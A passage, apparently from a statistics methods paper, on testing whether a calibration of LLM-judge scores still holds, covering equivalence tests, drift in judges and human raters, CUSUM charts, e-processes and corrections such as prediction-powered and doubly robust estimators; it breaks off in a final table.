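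The pass rates suggest a simpler explanation than the self-preference that Landesberg and Narayan blame. GPT-4o-mini's solutions passed 6.5 percentage points less often than the source's, and the mean residual is also −0.065, so the calibration picked up essentially none of the drop in quality. A function that ignored the scores and predicted 87.4% for every policy would have produced the same error. With the deliberately faulty code, the calibration captured only 0.034 of a drop of 0.314.

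We would expect this from a judge that can barely tell working code from faulty code, whoever wrote it (Youden's J averaged only 0.05). With such a judge, the calibrated mean stays near the source's base rate, much as it did when Landesberg and Narayan varied the share of wins in their labelled set. Self-preference may also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the judge's weakness. A researcher could separate them by having a different model of similar accuracy judge the same solutions, or by having GPT-4o-mini judge another model that passes about 81% of the time. Under either explanation, Landesberg and Narayan are right to advise never letting a model judge itself without an audit.

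The same reasoning makes the two passes weaker evidence. Both policies had almost exactly the source's pass rate, so the constant prediction of 87.4% would have passed too. An evaluator can check for this by repeating the test with the source's average outcome in place of f. If that also passes, the new policy is too similar to the source for the audit to show whether the scores help predict outcomes.

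The code experiment also shows that detecting an ordinary failure can take many labels. When the outcome is pass or fail and the judge is weak, the residuals vary almost as much as the outcomes do. For GPT-4o-mini, their standard deviation would be about 0.39, twice the figure used in the power calculation. At the usual 5% level, an audit would have detected the bias of 0.065 about 22% of the time with 50 labels and about 65% of the time with 200. An evaluator who used the recommended 50 to 200 labels could easily have missed this failure, which was the most realistic in either experiment.

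### Why a non-significant result is not a pass

As in the comparison of labelled environments, a non-significant result may only mean that there were too few labels. If the true bias is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the test fails to detect the bias 58% of the time with 50 labels and 80% of the time with 20. An evaluator who treats non-significance as a pass can therefore improve the chance of passing by collecting fewer labels. The Bonferroni correction makes this worse, because its stricter threshold for rejection makes it easier for each policy to pass.

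An early release of Landesberg and Narayan's software seems to have read the test this way. Its example reports a mean error of +0.007 from 48 labels, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.06, and returns "PASS", which, according to the documentation, means the calibration is still valid. The interval includes zero, but also a bias of 0.05. Version 0.11.0 of *CJE* can return "INCONCLUSIVE" as well as pass or fail, and it marks a reused calibration as not checked until someone audits it with held-out labels.

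An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first chooses a margin δ, the largest bias she can tolerate. The test then assumes that the bias is at least that large and asks whether the data rule this out. It consists of two one-sided t-tests at the 5% level:

- The first tests whether the mean residual is greater than −δ.
- The second tests whether the mean residual is less than +δ.

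The calibration passes only if both tests are significant. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the mean residual to lie between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

If the whole interval lies beyond +δ or below −δ, the calibration fails. If the interval crosses either limit, the audit is inconclusive and the evaluator needs more labels or a wider margin. The two kinds of test can disagree in both directions, as these examples with a margin of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2 show:

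| Labels | Mean residual | 90% interval | Ordinary t-test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.01 | −0.04 to +0.06 | Not significant | Inconclusive |
| 200 | +0.01 | −0.01 to +0.03 | Not significant | Pass |
| 800 | +0.02 | +0.01 to +0.03 | Significant | Pass |
| 200 | −0.09 | −0.11 to −0.07 | Significant | Fail |

In the third row, the audit is large enough to show both that the calibration is slightly wrong and that the error is too small to matter. An ordinary test would reject this usable calibration because the evaluator collected so much data.

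The margin should depend on the decision that the estimate will inform. The *CJE* documentation gives an example with invented data in which a candidate model has no labels, so its estimate uses the production model's calibration. The candidate's estimated mean is 0.824, against 0.786 for the production model, a lead of 0.038. If f overestimates the candidate's mean by 0.038, the lead disappears. An audit of this comparison therefore needs a margin below 0.038.

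In this example, the candidate's confidence interval is 0.12 wide and the production model's is 0.18 wide, even though only the production model has labels. The candidate's interval is narrower because it leaves out the possibility that the borrowed calibration is wrong for the candidate's responses. A reader who didn't know this would think the candidate's estimate was more reliable.

Equivalence tests need slightly more labels than the power calculation gives. If the true bias is zero, an audit has an 80% chance of passing when the margin δ is about 2.93 standard errors. With a standard deviation of 0.2, 50 labels are enough for a margin of 0.08 and 200 for a margin of 0.04, but a margin of 0.02 takes about 860. If the true bias is 0.01, a margin of 0.02 takes about 2,500 labels, because the evaluator must distinguish a bias of 0.01 from one of 0.02.

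With this many labels, reusing f may save little. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.3, then 860 labels estimate the policy's mean with a standard error of 0.01 without any calibration. An audit for a tight margin is therefore worth doing mainly if the evaluator can reuse the calibration after it passes, for example on many more responses from the same policy. Where a margin of 0.05 or 0.1 is enough, an audit with 50 to 200 labels is reasonable.

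An evaluator who runs equivalence tests on several policies needs to guard against passing a bad one. If she tests four bad policies at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes can approach 20%. Dividing the level by the number of policies reduces this risk by making each test harder to pass. Repeating the audit every month raises a similar problem.

### Errors that cancel

The mean residual can be zero even if f is wrong for every group of cases. Suppose half the prompts ask for advice and half ask for code. At every score, f predicts 0.7 for both, but the true mean is 0.8 for advice and 0.6 for code. The residuals average +0.1 for advice and −0.1 for code, so their overall mean is zero and the calibrated mean of 0.7 equals the true overall mean.

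More audit labels would only confirm this. But anyone who uses f to compare the two kinds of prompt will wrongly conclude that the policy handles them equally well. The mean residual also depends on the mix of prompts. If the share of code rises to 80%, it becomes 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.06, although the policy, the judge and the raters have not changed.

Errors can cancel between scores too. Suppose every prompt has the same mix of responses, and the residual averages +0.1 in the lower half of the scores and −0.1 in the upper half. These errors cancel, so the calibration passes for this policy. If the developer then returns the highest-scoring of eight responses, more than 99% of the returned responses come from the upper half, and f overestimates the mean by almost 0.1. Best-of-n selection preserves the average outcome at each score, so f's error at each score stays the same.

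The evaluator can find such errors by computing the mean residual in each of several score bands. Landesberg and Narayan suggest ten bands with equal numbers of responses. Testing each band takes far more labels than the overall test. With 200 labels, each band has only 20, and the smallest detectable bias in a band is about 0.16 after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. With two bands of 100 labels each, it is about 0.06. Fewer, wider bands are more useful in a small audit, unless errors cancel within a band.

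Another option is to fit a straight line to the residuals as a function of the score. If f is too low at low scores and too high at high ones, the line slopes downwards, and a single test of the slope uses all the labels. A line can miss other patterns, such as an f that is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, so it is also worth plotting the residuals against the score.

Checks by subgroup work the same way, but small groups may need extra labels. Suppose 5% of prompts are in Swahili and f overestimates the responses to them by 0.3. This shifts the overall mean by only 0.015, which an audit of 200 labels would usually miss. A random sample of 200 would include only about ten Swahili prompts, giving a standard error of 0.06 for that group. If the evaluator deliberately draws 50 labels from the group, the standard error falls to 0.03. When she computes the overall mean residual,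 she must give those labels less weight so that the group counts for 5% of the total.

She should also choose the subgroups before looking at the residuals. If she tests 20 groups at the 5% level and f is right for all of them, on average one will still appear to fail. If a group stands out only after she has searched through many, she needs a fresh labelled sample to confirm the error.

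## Changes over time

A calibration can fail over time because the prompts, the policy, the judge or the raters' standards have changed. Each change needs a different repair, and an evaluator can't tell which repair to make from a shift in the mean residual alone.

### Telling the sources apart

She can find out if she keeps a fixed set of responses from the time when she fitted f, with their prompts, scores and outcome labels. At each later check she makes three measurements:

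1. The current judge rescores the fixed set. The judge shift is the average change in f(S).
2. The current raters relabel the fixed set. The rater shift is the average change in Y.
3. The current judge and raters assess a random sample of fresh responses. The fresh residual is the average of Y − f(S) in that sample.

If the residuals on the fixed set averaged zero at the start, they now average the rater shift minus the judge shift. The fresh responses face the same judge and raters as the fixed set, so any further difference comes from the responses:

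fresh residual = rater shift − judge shift + response shift

Suppose the judge has become more lenient by 0.05, the raters have become stricter by 0.04, and the fresh residual is −0.12. The judge and the raters account for −0.09. The remaining −0.03 is the response shift, which comes from new prompts or a new policy. Leaving sampling error aside, the main patterns are:

| Judge shift | Rater shift | Fresh residual | Reading |
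|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No sign of a change |
| +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | The judge became more lenient |
| 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | The raters became stricter |
| +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 | Both of these happened |
| −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | Judge and raters became stricter together, and f still gives the right average |
| 0 | 0 | −0.05 | Ambiguous: new prompts, a new policy or both |
| +0.05 | 0 | 0 | Ambiguous: the judge is more lenient only on old responses, or a response shift offsets the change |
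| 0 | −0.05 | 0 | Ambiguous in the same way, with the raters in place of the judge |

An evaluator can separate the effect of new prompts from the effect of a new policy by running the old policy on the new prompts and having the results labelled. This works only while the old model is available, and providers can withdraw models at short notice. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested twelve judges on student essays, and a provider cut off access to one of them during the testing.

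The response shift can also include changes in the judge that the fixed set doesn't detect. If a new judge is lenient only towards a style that no old response used, rescoring the old responses won't reveal the leniency, and the whole error will look like a change in the responses. The evaluator should therefore add new responses to the fixed set from time to time, and rescore and relabel the old and new sets together at least once so that she can link them.

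A rater shift may occur because the same people changed their standards or because different people did the rating. Having some of the original raters relabel part of the set helps to show which happened. The old responses should be hidden among new ones. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) did this with two annotators who judged whether examples of a rhetorical device were annoying. One gave 61 of 80 repeats the same label as before, and switched labels to "annoying" about as often as away from it. The other was more consistent on the repeats, but called 5.6% of recent examples annoying in one batch and 10.0% in a batch labelled on a different day.

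Judges vary between runs too, so the evaluator should score the fixed set twice at the start to see how much variation is normal. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that chatbots' judgments differed from one day to the next, most likely because the items came in a different order. Waiting a month changed a judgment less than switching to another chatbot did.

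### How much judges change between versions

Replacing a judge with a later version can change the scores drastically. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models rate papers under review at ICLR, a machine learning conference, on a scale from 1 to 4. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share rated 3 or 4 fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, which was released seven months later. On 60 papers, it fell by 53 points from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

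On a smaller sample, Guo ran every Opus version in between. The shares were 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12%, so the decline was uneven and spread over more than one release. Rerunning the same version moved at most 5 of 24 papers across the line. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the oldest and newest Opus still differed by 79 points.

The two Opus versions still ranked papers fairly similarly. On 57 further papers, their percentile estimates correlated at 0.73, but the share rated 3 or 4 differed by 44 percentage points. An evaluator who monitored only the correlation between versions could have missed most of the change in how high the ratings were.

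Sunkavalli found smaller shifts on 977 Portuguese essays, which the judges marked out of 1,000. All five version changes moved the average mark, by up to 133 points. A fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. Rescoring a small fixed set is therefore an easy way to check for shifts, at least large ones.

New versions aren't always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested updates of three open-weight models on research proposals and distinguish three kinds of change:

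- The origin moves, so all scores rise or fall together. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations.
- The order changes, so some proposals overtake others.
- The resolution drops, so the judge stops distinguishing between proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of them the same score.

Refitting f to the new scores and the old labels corrects for a change in origin or order, because it pairs each response's label with that response's new score. Converting old scores into new ones works only for a change in origin. Refitting can't restore lost resolution, so Zhang and Yang advise withholding a judge that has lost it.

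They also found that a fixed set can exaggerate a shift. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on 48 specially chosen proposals, but by only 0.11 on a wider pool, where the difference was within sampling error. A random sample of ordinary responses is safer for estimating the size of a shift than a set of deliberately clear or flawed ones.

### How human ratings change

Human standards can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of voters who chose "both are bad" averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among returning voters, each compared only with themselves, it rose by 1.90 points a month, so a change in who votes can't explain the whole trend.

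The rankings were steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. An outcome such as "acceptable to the user" would therefore have drifted, while one such as "better than the other response" would have stayed roughly the same.

The models were fixed but the prompts were not, so harder questions could have produced some of the rise. Controlling for language, topic and difficulty reduced the trend only to about 1.6 points a month, but the data contain no prompt text, and the controls may have missed some changes in the prompts. Relabelling old responses would settle the question because it keeps both the models and the prompts fixed.

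Other unchanged models were a useful reference even without relabelling. For each of 18 models with many votes, Chen and his co-authors estimated the monthly changes from pairs that did not include that model and subtracted them. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

*Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) held the judge fixed instead of the responses. One family of language models had reviewed ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025, all within three months and with the same prompt. If the papers had changed and the human reviewers had not, the link between writing style and ratings should have moved similarly for both kinds of reviewer. The standardised coefficient for long general-purpose words fell from 0.142 to −0.015 among the human reviewers but stayed at about 0.08 for the models.

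This suggests that human reviewers stopped rewarding elaborate vocabulary once language models made it easy to produce. A judge calibrated on the older reviews would now overrate papers that use it. The argument assumes that changes in the papers affect human reviewers and the judge alike, and keeping the judge fixed doesn't guarantee this.

There is less direct evidence from relabelling. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated the same images again after six months. Agreement with the earlier ratings was moderate (a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the annotator had become more critical of errors in how the images represented the community. We can't tell from one person's ratings how common such changes are.

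### The longer record in medicine

Researchers have followed some clinical risk models for a decade. These models apply a fixed formula to a patient's records, so their scores don't depend on a judge, and when the outcome is death, it doesn't depend on raters' standards either. Any change in calibration must then come from changes in the patients, their care or the way hospitals record data.

EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland:

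| Period | Average predicted risk | Observed deaths | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (2001) | 5.6% | 4.1% | −1.5 points |
| End (2011) | 7.6% | 2.8% | −4.8 points |

The formula was fixed, so its average prediction rose because the patients' recorded risk factors worsened. Yet fewer patients died. Better surgery and care are a likely explanation, although more thorough recording of risk factors would also have raised the predictions.

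The same article describes models that predict acute kidney injury in hospital patients. Researchers developed them on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk. But the models ranked patients about as well as before. The c-statistic, the probability that a patient who develops the injury has a higher predicted risk than one who doesn't, stayed around 0.75.

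In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) developed seven kinds of model on 2006 admissions to predict death within 30 days. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, which covers both groups of Veterans Affairs patients, reports that calibration deteriorated under all seven methods. Random forests and neural networks drifted less than regressions, so the choice of method can slow the decline.

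Drift can leave the shape of the calibration unchanged. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined a Silesian intensive care registry from 2010 to 2020. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 associations with death differed between eras. Many of these changes offset each other, so the fitted model's main error was predicting too many deaths overall in the final years.

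*Validation is not enough*, a study of deployed clinical AI systems, found that missing inputs and delayed data tracked the loss of calibration more closely than changes in the patients did. An evaluator of language models could watch for similar faults, such as truncated responses and failed calls to the judge, without collecting labels.

### Testing every week

Landesberg and Narayan propose repeating the mean-residual audit for each time window, although the experiments they report compare policies, not periods. Repetition creates a problem of its own. If the calibration never changes and an evaluator runs 20 independent weekly tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is

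1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

If an evaluator runs an independent test of a calibration every week at the 5% level, and the calibration still holds, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. A Bonferroni correction for 20 weeks of tests keeps the chance of a false alarm over that period below 5%. But with 50 labels a week and a residual standard deviation of 0.2, it cuts the chance of detecting a bias of 0.05 in a given week from 42% to 10%. The correction also requires the evaluator to know in advance how many tests she will run.

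*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) evaluates the common practice of testing a rolling window of data at the 5% level each time a new observation arrives. Among streams in which nothing changed, this practice raised false alarms in 75% on one dataset and 67% on another.

### A cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations that persist from week to week. Let z_t be the amount by which f overestimates the outcome in week t, divided by its standard error. The chart starts at C₀ = 0 and follows the rule

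C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k)

It raises an alarm when C_t exceeds a limit h. The allowance k makes the sum fall back towards zero in ordinary weeks. With k = 0.5, h = 4 and a standard error of 0.028, a run might look like this:

| Week | Mean residual | z | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.008 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.017 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.025 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.040 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | −0.023 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
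| 6 | −0.048 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 7 | −0.031 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 8 | −0.045 | 1.6 | 4.5 (alarm) |

No weekly z reaches 1.96, so a weekly test at the 5% level would have missed the change. If the weekly values are independent and normally distributed, this chart raises a false alarm about once every 340 weeks and takes about eight weeks on average to detect a bias of one standard error. A second chart with the sign of z reversed detects underestimates.

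The chart also adds up any constant error from fitting f. If f was already too high by 0.013, a typical error for a fit to 250 labels, false alarms would come about every 31 weeks. To detect changes since the start, the evaluator should measure deviations from the mean residual in a large first audit instead of from zero.

### A test valid at any stopping time

Even a well-tuned CUSUM chart eventually raises a false alarm. An e-process limits the probability of ever raising one, however often the evaluator looks at the results and whenever she decides to stop. It works like a series of bets against the calibration. For residuals r_i between −1 and 1, the amount won after n labels is

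W_n = (1 − λ₁r₁) × (1 − λ₂r₂) × … × (1 − λₙrₙ)

The evaluator chooses each stake λ_i, between 0 and 1, before she sees the label. If f is right on average, each factor has an expected value of 1, so no betting strategy makes W grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that W ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For α = 0.05, she raises an alarm when W reaches 20.

With every stake at 0.5, the first six labels might give:

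| Label | Residual | Factor | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | +0.1 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 1.20 | 1.31 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| 5 | +0.2 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 6 | −0.4 | 1.20 | 1.56 |

If f overestimates by 0.1 and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, W grows by about 4.5% per label and reaches 20 after roughly 70 labels. This process detects only overestimates, so the evaluator runs a second process with plus signs to detect underestimates and raises both limits to 40.

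With a fixed stake, W shrinks while the calibration still holds. After 1,000 labels without a change, W would be around 0.007, and detecting the same bias would then take about 180 labels instead of 70. Li sets each stake from the earlier data, so the stakes stay small until a deviation appears.

Li applies an e-process to the judge's scores on a fixed set of 200 human-labelled responses, rescoring one response for every five new items. Li uses a second process to detect a fall in the product's quality. If the process on the fixed set raises an alarm first, or soon after the other does, Li attributes the alarm to a change in the judge. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, this rule identified the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another.

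The fixed set has to be large enough and rescored often enough. With 50 responses and one rescoring per 20 items, the rule detected the same replacement in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. In a simulation with a much harsher judge, the smaller set showed the change so slowly that the rule attributed it to the product in 48 of 60 runs, although only the judge had changed. Li's method also treats the old human labels as correct, so it can't detect a rater shift.

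A calibrated Page-Hinkley detector, a close relative of the CUSUM chart, detected the replacement in only 8% of runs on the first dataset and 40% on the second. This favours the e-process for small judge changes, but the evidence is a single comparison that used one way of setting the detector's limits.

### Outcomes that take months to observe

If an outcome takes six months to observe, the latest complete test of the calibration uses responses from six months ago. If a change in April makes f wrong, the first affected outcomes arrive in October, and a chart that needs eight weeks of them raises an alarm in December.

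The evaluator can still test the judge immediately, because the responses in the fixed set already have outcomes. But she can't relabel the set if the outcome is an event. For example, nobody can observe whether a patient from 2001 would have survived the same operation in 2011. She then can't distinguish a change in how outcomes arise from a change in the responses.

An early outcome M can shorten part of the delay. The expected final outcome at a given score is

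E[Y | s] = Σ_m P(m | s) E[Y | m, s]

Recent data update the first term. The second, which connects the early outcome to the final one, is still six months old.

Suppose an assistant helps people stop smoking, and the outcome is whether they are abstinent after six months. Among earlier users whose conversations got a certain score, 80% were abstinent after two weeks. Of those who were, 60% were also abstinent at six months, compared with 10% of the others, so f predicts 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. If only 60% of recent users with the same score are abstinent after two weeks, the updated prediction is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40.

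Suppose later relapses have also become more common, so that only 40% of those abstinent at two weeks are still abstinent at six months. The true figure is then 0.28, and the two-week data don't show the further drop. An early outcome can therefore give a warning and update part of the prediction, but it can't replace a test on the final outcome. The warning can also be false, as it was with the low early earnings of Job Corps participants.

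The evaluator also shouldn't test f on only the first final outcomes to arrive. A relapse may be known within days, but a success takes six months to confirm, so three months after the conversations every settled case is a failure, however well the assistant works. She can instead compare the three-month relapse rate among recent users with the rate among source users.

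## Estimating the outcome after a failed test

If an audit rejects mean transport, f gives the wrong average for the target. The evaluator can still estimate the target's mean outcome, but the method depends on what data she has:

| What she has | What she can do | What she has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels and covariates Z that explain the change | Average f(S, Z) over the target, or reweight the source labels | S and Z form an admissible set |
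| A random sample of target labels | Add the mean residual, or refit f | Nothing about transport |
| Neither | Give a range | A limit on the mean residual |

### Reweighting the source labels

In the earlier example, Z was the type of prompt. At a score of 4, f was 0.9 for advice and 0.6 for code, and code's share of responses with that score rose from 50% to 80%. Averaging f(S, Z) over the target responses with that score gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66.

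The evaluator can get the same answer by weighting each source label by the density ratio, which is how many times as common that kind of case is in the target as in the source:

w(s, z) = P*(s, z) / P(s, z)

E_target[Y] = E_source[w(S, Z) Y]

Here the weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for advice and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for code. Averaging f requires a good model of the outcome, while reweighting requires a good estimate of w.

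Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative. With weights of 0.4 and 1.6, 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of about 735. If code made up 5% of the source and 95% of the target, each code label would get a weight of 19, and 1,000 labels would have an effective sample size of about 55. If the source contained no code, weighting could not correct for its absence.

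The problem is much worse for text, because small differences across many features multiply. Suppose responses have 100 independent features, such as whether they contain a list, and each feature occurs in 50% of source responses and 60% of target responses. With 1,000 labels, reweighting by one feature gives an effective sample size of about 960, but reweighting by all 100 reduces it to about 20. If only three of the features affect the relation between scores and outcomes, reweighting by those three removes the same bias and gives an effective sample size of about 890.

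*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (ICML 2026) attributes the failure of existing methods on text to such "information overload". Its method, RoWCI, reduces each text to a structured state that explains the judge's errors and computes weights from that state alone. It applies these weights to conformal inference, which gives each response an interval meant to contain the true rating with a chosen probability. When the model, the response policy or the topic changed, RoWCI's intervals contained the true rating at a rate closer to the chosen probability than the other tested methods' intervals did. *Range-GRPO* (2026) uses RoWCI while training a model, since each update moves the responses further from the labelled ones.

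These results concern intervals for single responses, not a policy's mean outcome. RoWCI also still needs an admissible set, because weights based on a reduced state are correct only if the state captures every relevant change. The simplest state is a group, such as the language of the prompt. *CS-WCP* (2026), which studies judges under a changing mix of traffic, notes that the standard guarantee for weighted intervals requires the exact density ratio. Errors in the estimated group shares can therefore invalidate the guarantee too.

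Weights based on prompts can't correct for a change of policy. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines models that answer the same questions with and without pressure from other models' answers. The questions are identical, so every weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing.

The evaluator could instead weight the old policy's responses by how much more often the new policy would produce them. Landesberg and Narayan tried this in their Chatbot Arena experiment. For the three policies that differed from the source, the effective sample size was below 1% of the 4,961 responses. Smoothing the weights raised it to between 82% and 95%, but the estimates put only 47% of policy pairs in the right order, slightly worse than guessing.

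Even when a high effective sample size shows that a few responses don't dominate the average, the old responses may not resemble the new ones. For each new policy, Landesberg and Narayan marked out a region that contained 90% of its typical responses, and only 19% to 49% of the old responses fell inside it. Running the new policy and scoring its own responses avoids the need for these weights.

### Correcting with target labels

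With labels for a random sample of target responses, the evaluator can correct the calibrated mean directly. She averages f over all n scored responses and adds the mean residual from the m labelled ones:

corrected mean = (1/n) Σ f(Sᵢ) + (1/m) Σ [Yⱼ − f(Sⱼ)]

Because both samples come from the target, the expected value is

E[f(S)] + E[Y] − E[f(S)] = E[Y]

The terms in f cancel, so the estimate is unbiased even if f is completely wrong, provided the labelled examples were chosen at random and not used to fit f. The method takes its name from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which calls the second term the rectifier. Survey statisticians have long known the method as the difference estimator, which *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) traces to work from 1976.

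For the policy that pads 60% of its responses, adding the mean residual of −0.227 to the calibrated mean of 0.727 gives the true mean, 0.5.

What transport adds is precision. If the two samples are separate, the variance of the corrected mean is

Var(f(S))/n + Var(Y − f(S))/m

With many scored responses, the second term dominates. If f transports, its residuals are usually small. For the padding judge's source policy, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.021, compared with 0.050 from averaging the labels alone. For the policy that pads more, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.045. The estimate is unbiased in both cases, but the scores save far fewer labels when the calibration fails.

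If f is bad enough, the residuals vary more than the outcomes do, and the correction is less precise than the labels alone. A tuning weight λ prevents this in large samples:

mean of the labels + λ × (mean of f over the scored responses − mean of f over the labelled ones)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the scores, and setting it to 1 gives the corrected mean above. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) proves that with a well-chosen weight, the large-sample variance is never higher than it would be using the labels alone. For the padding policy, the best λ is about 0.69 and the standard error is 0.043.

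Chen and colleagues show that the most precise version uses the target's own E[Y | S] in place of f. If the judge only passes or fails responses, choosing the best λ gives the same precision. With more than two scores, a flexible curve can be more precise when the relationship between scores and outcomes isn't linear.

They also tested the estimators on human votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They treated a random tenth of the votes, 41 to 49 per comparison, as labelled. The 90% intervals had these average widths over 1,000 random splits:

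| Estimator | Width of the interval for the win rate |
|---|---|
| Best λ, or a fitted E[Y \| S] | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Raw verdicts plus the mean residual | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |

The usual formula for a proportion gives intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from the same labels alone, so these judges seem to have added no precision. They were weak, with Youden's J from 0.14 to 0.46, and even at 0.46 the scores could have narrowed an interval by only about 10%. The experiment is good evidence that random labels protect against a biased judge, but it doesn't show that the judge is worth using.

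### Refitting the function

The evaluator can fit a new f to the target labels instead of adding a constant. For the padding policy, the value for a pass would fall from 0.909 to about 0.625. Refitting estimates the mean almost as precisely as the constant correction does, and it also corrects f at each score, which she needs if she plans to select the best of several responses.

Refitting takes more labels, because each part of the curve depends on the labels near it. With 50 labels, adding the mean residual is usually safer. With several hundred, she can refit and check the result by score band.

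Landesberg and Narayan compute each residual from a version of f fitted without that response's group, so that they can use the same labels for fitting and correcting. They repeat the whole procedure on resampled data to get an interval. In their experiment, these intervals contained the true mean about 95% of the time, compared with 70% to 89% for intervals that allowed for uncertainty in f but left out the residual correction.

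### When only the source has labels

Prediction-powered inference fails if the labels come from another environment. In the base-rate example, adding the source's mean residual to the target's pass rate gave 0.29 when the truth was 0.2. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, address this by weighting the source residuals:

estimate = target average of f + source average of w × (Y − f)

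Their weights also correct for raters who skip some responses. If f ignores some relevant difference, the weighted residuals correct it. If the estimated weight ŵ is wrong but f is right, the residuals average zero at every value of the covariates, so the weights don't matter. In general, if μ is the true average outcome given the covariates, the bias is

E_source[(ŵ − w)(μ − f)]

If the weights are typically off by 0.1 and the predictions by 0.05, the bias is at most 0.005. This property is called double robustness. It also explains why random target labels are so useful. With them, the correct weight is exactly 1 for every response, so the error in the weights is zero, and so is the bias, whatever f is.

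Guerdan and colleagues reduce each prompt and response to 15 numbers with a text-embedding model, and add the rater's characteristics. They avoid estimating two densities and dividing one by the other, which is unstable. Instead, when nobody skips a rating, they choose the function b that minimises

E_source[b²] − 2 E_target[b]

Since E_target[b] equals E_source[wb], this expression is the average squared distance between b and w minus a constant. The evaluator can therefore minimise this distance using samples from the two environments, without knowing w.

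They tested the method on two collections of conversations, PRISM and DICES, with simulated changes in content, raters and skipped ratings. These are averages over all the conditions, for nominal 95% intervals:

| Estimator | PRISM error (scale 1–100) | PRISM coverage | DICES error (scale 1–4) | DICES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Predictions alone | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
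| Prediction-powered, best λ | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| Doubly robust, two separate models | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, direct weights | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The doubly robust method is clearly the best of these, but its intervals still fail to contain the true value too often on DICES. DICES is the more relevant test because the "human" ratings for PRISM came from GPT-5.

The method assumes that people with the same characteristics would rate the same content alike in both environments, and the simulation is built so that they do. If the raters' standards have changed, or the 15 numbers leave out what makes a new policy's responses worse, the estimate can be wrong even when the weights and predictions look accurate. Chen and colleagues assume random labels and leave changed distributions to future work. Random target labels are the easier of the two requirements to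 verify because the evaluator controls the sampling.

### Choosing between reuse and correction

Even when the test passes, the evaluator can choose whether to correct the mean with the audit sample. Suppose she has 100 target labels with a residual standard deviation of 0.2, and enough scored responses that they add negligible sampling error. The corrected mean then has a standard error of 0.2/√100 = 0.020. If she fitted f to about 1,100 source labels, the uncorrected mean has a standard error of 0.006, but it may be biased.

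Reuse has the smaller average squared error if

bias² + 0.006² < 0.020²

which means a bias below 0.019. But the audit reliably detects only a bias of 0.056 or more. Between these two values, reuse is worse than correction and the test will often pass anyway.

Statisticians call this strategy test-then-pool: use the old data if a test finds no difference, and otherwise rely on the new data. The following table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of four strategies:

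| Bias of f | Always reuse | Always correct | Correct only if the test fails | Add 52% of the mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
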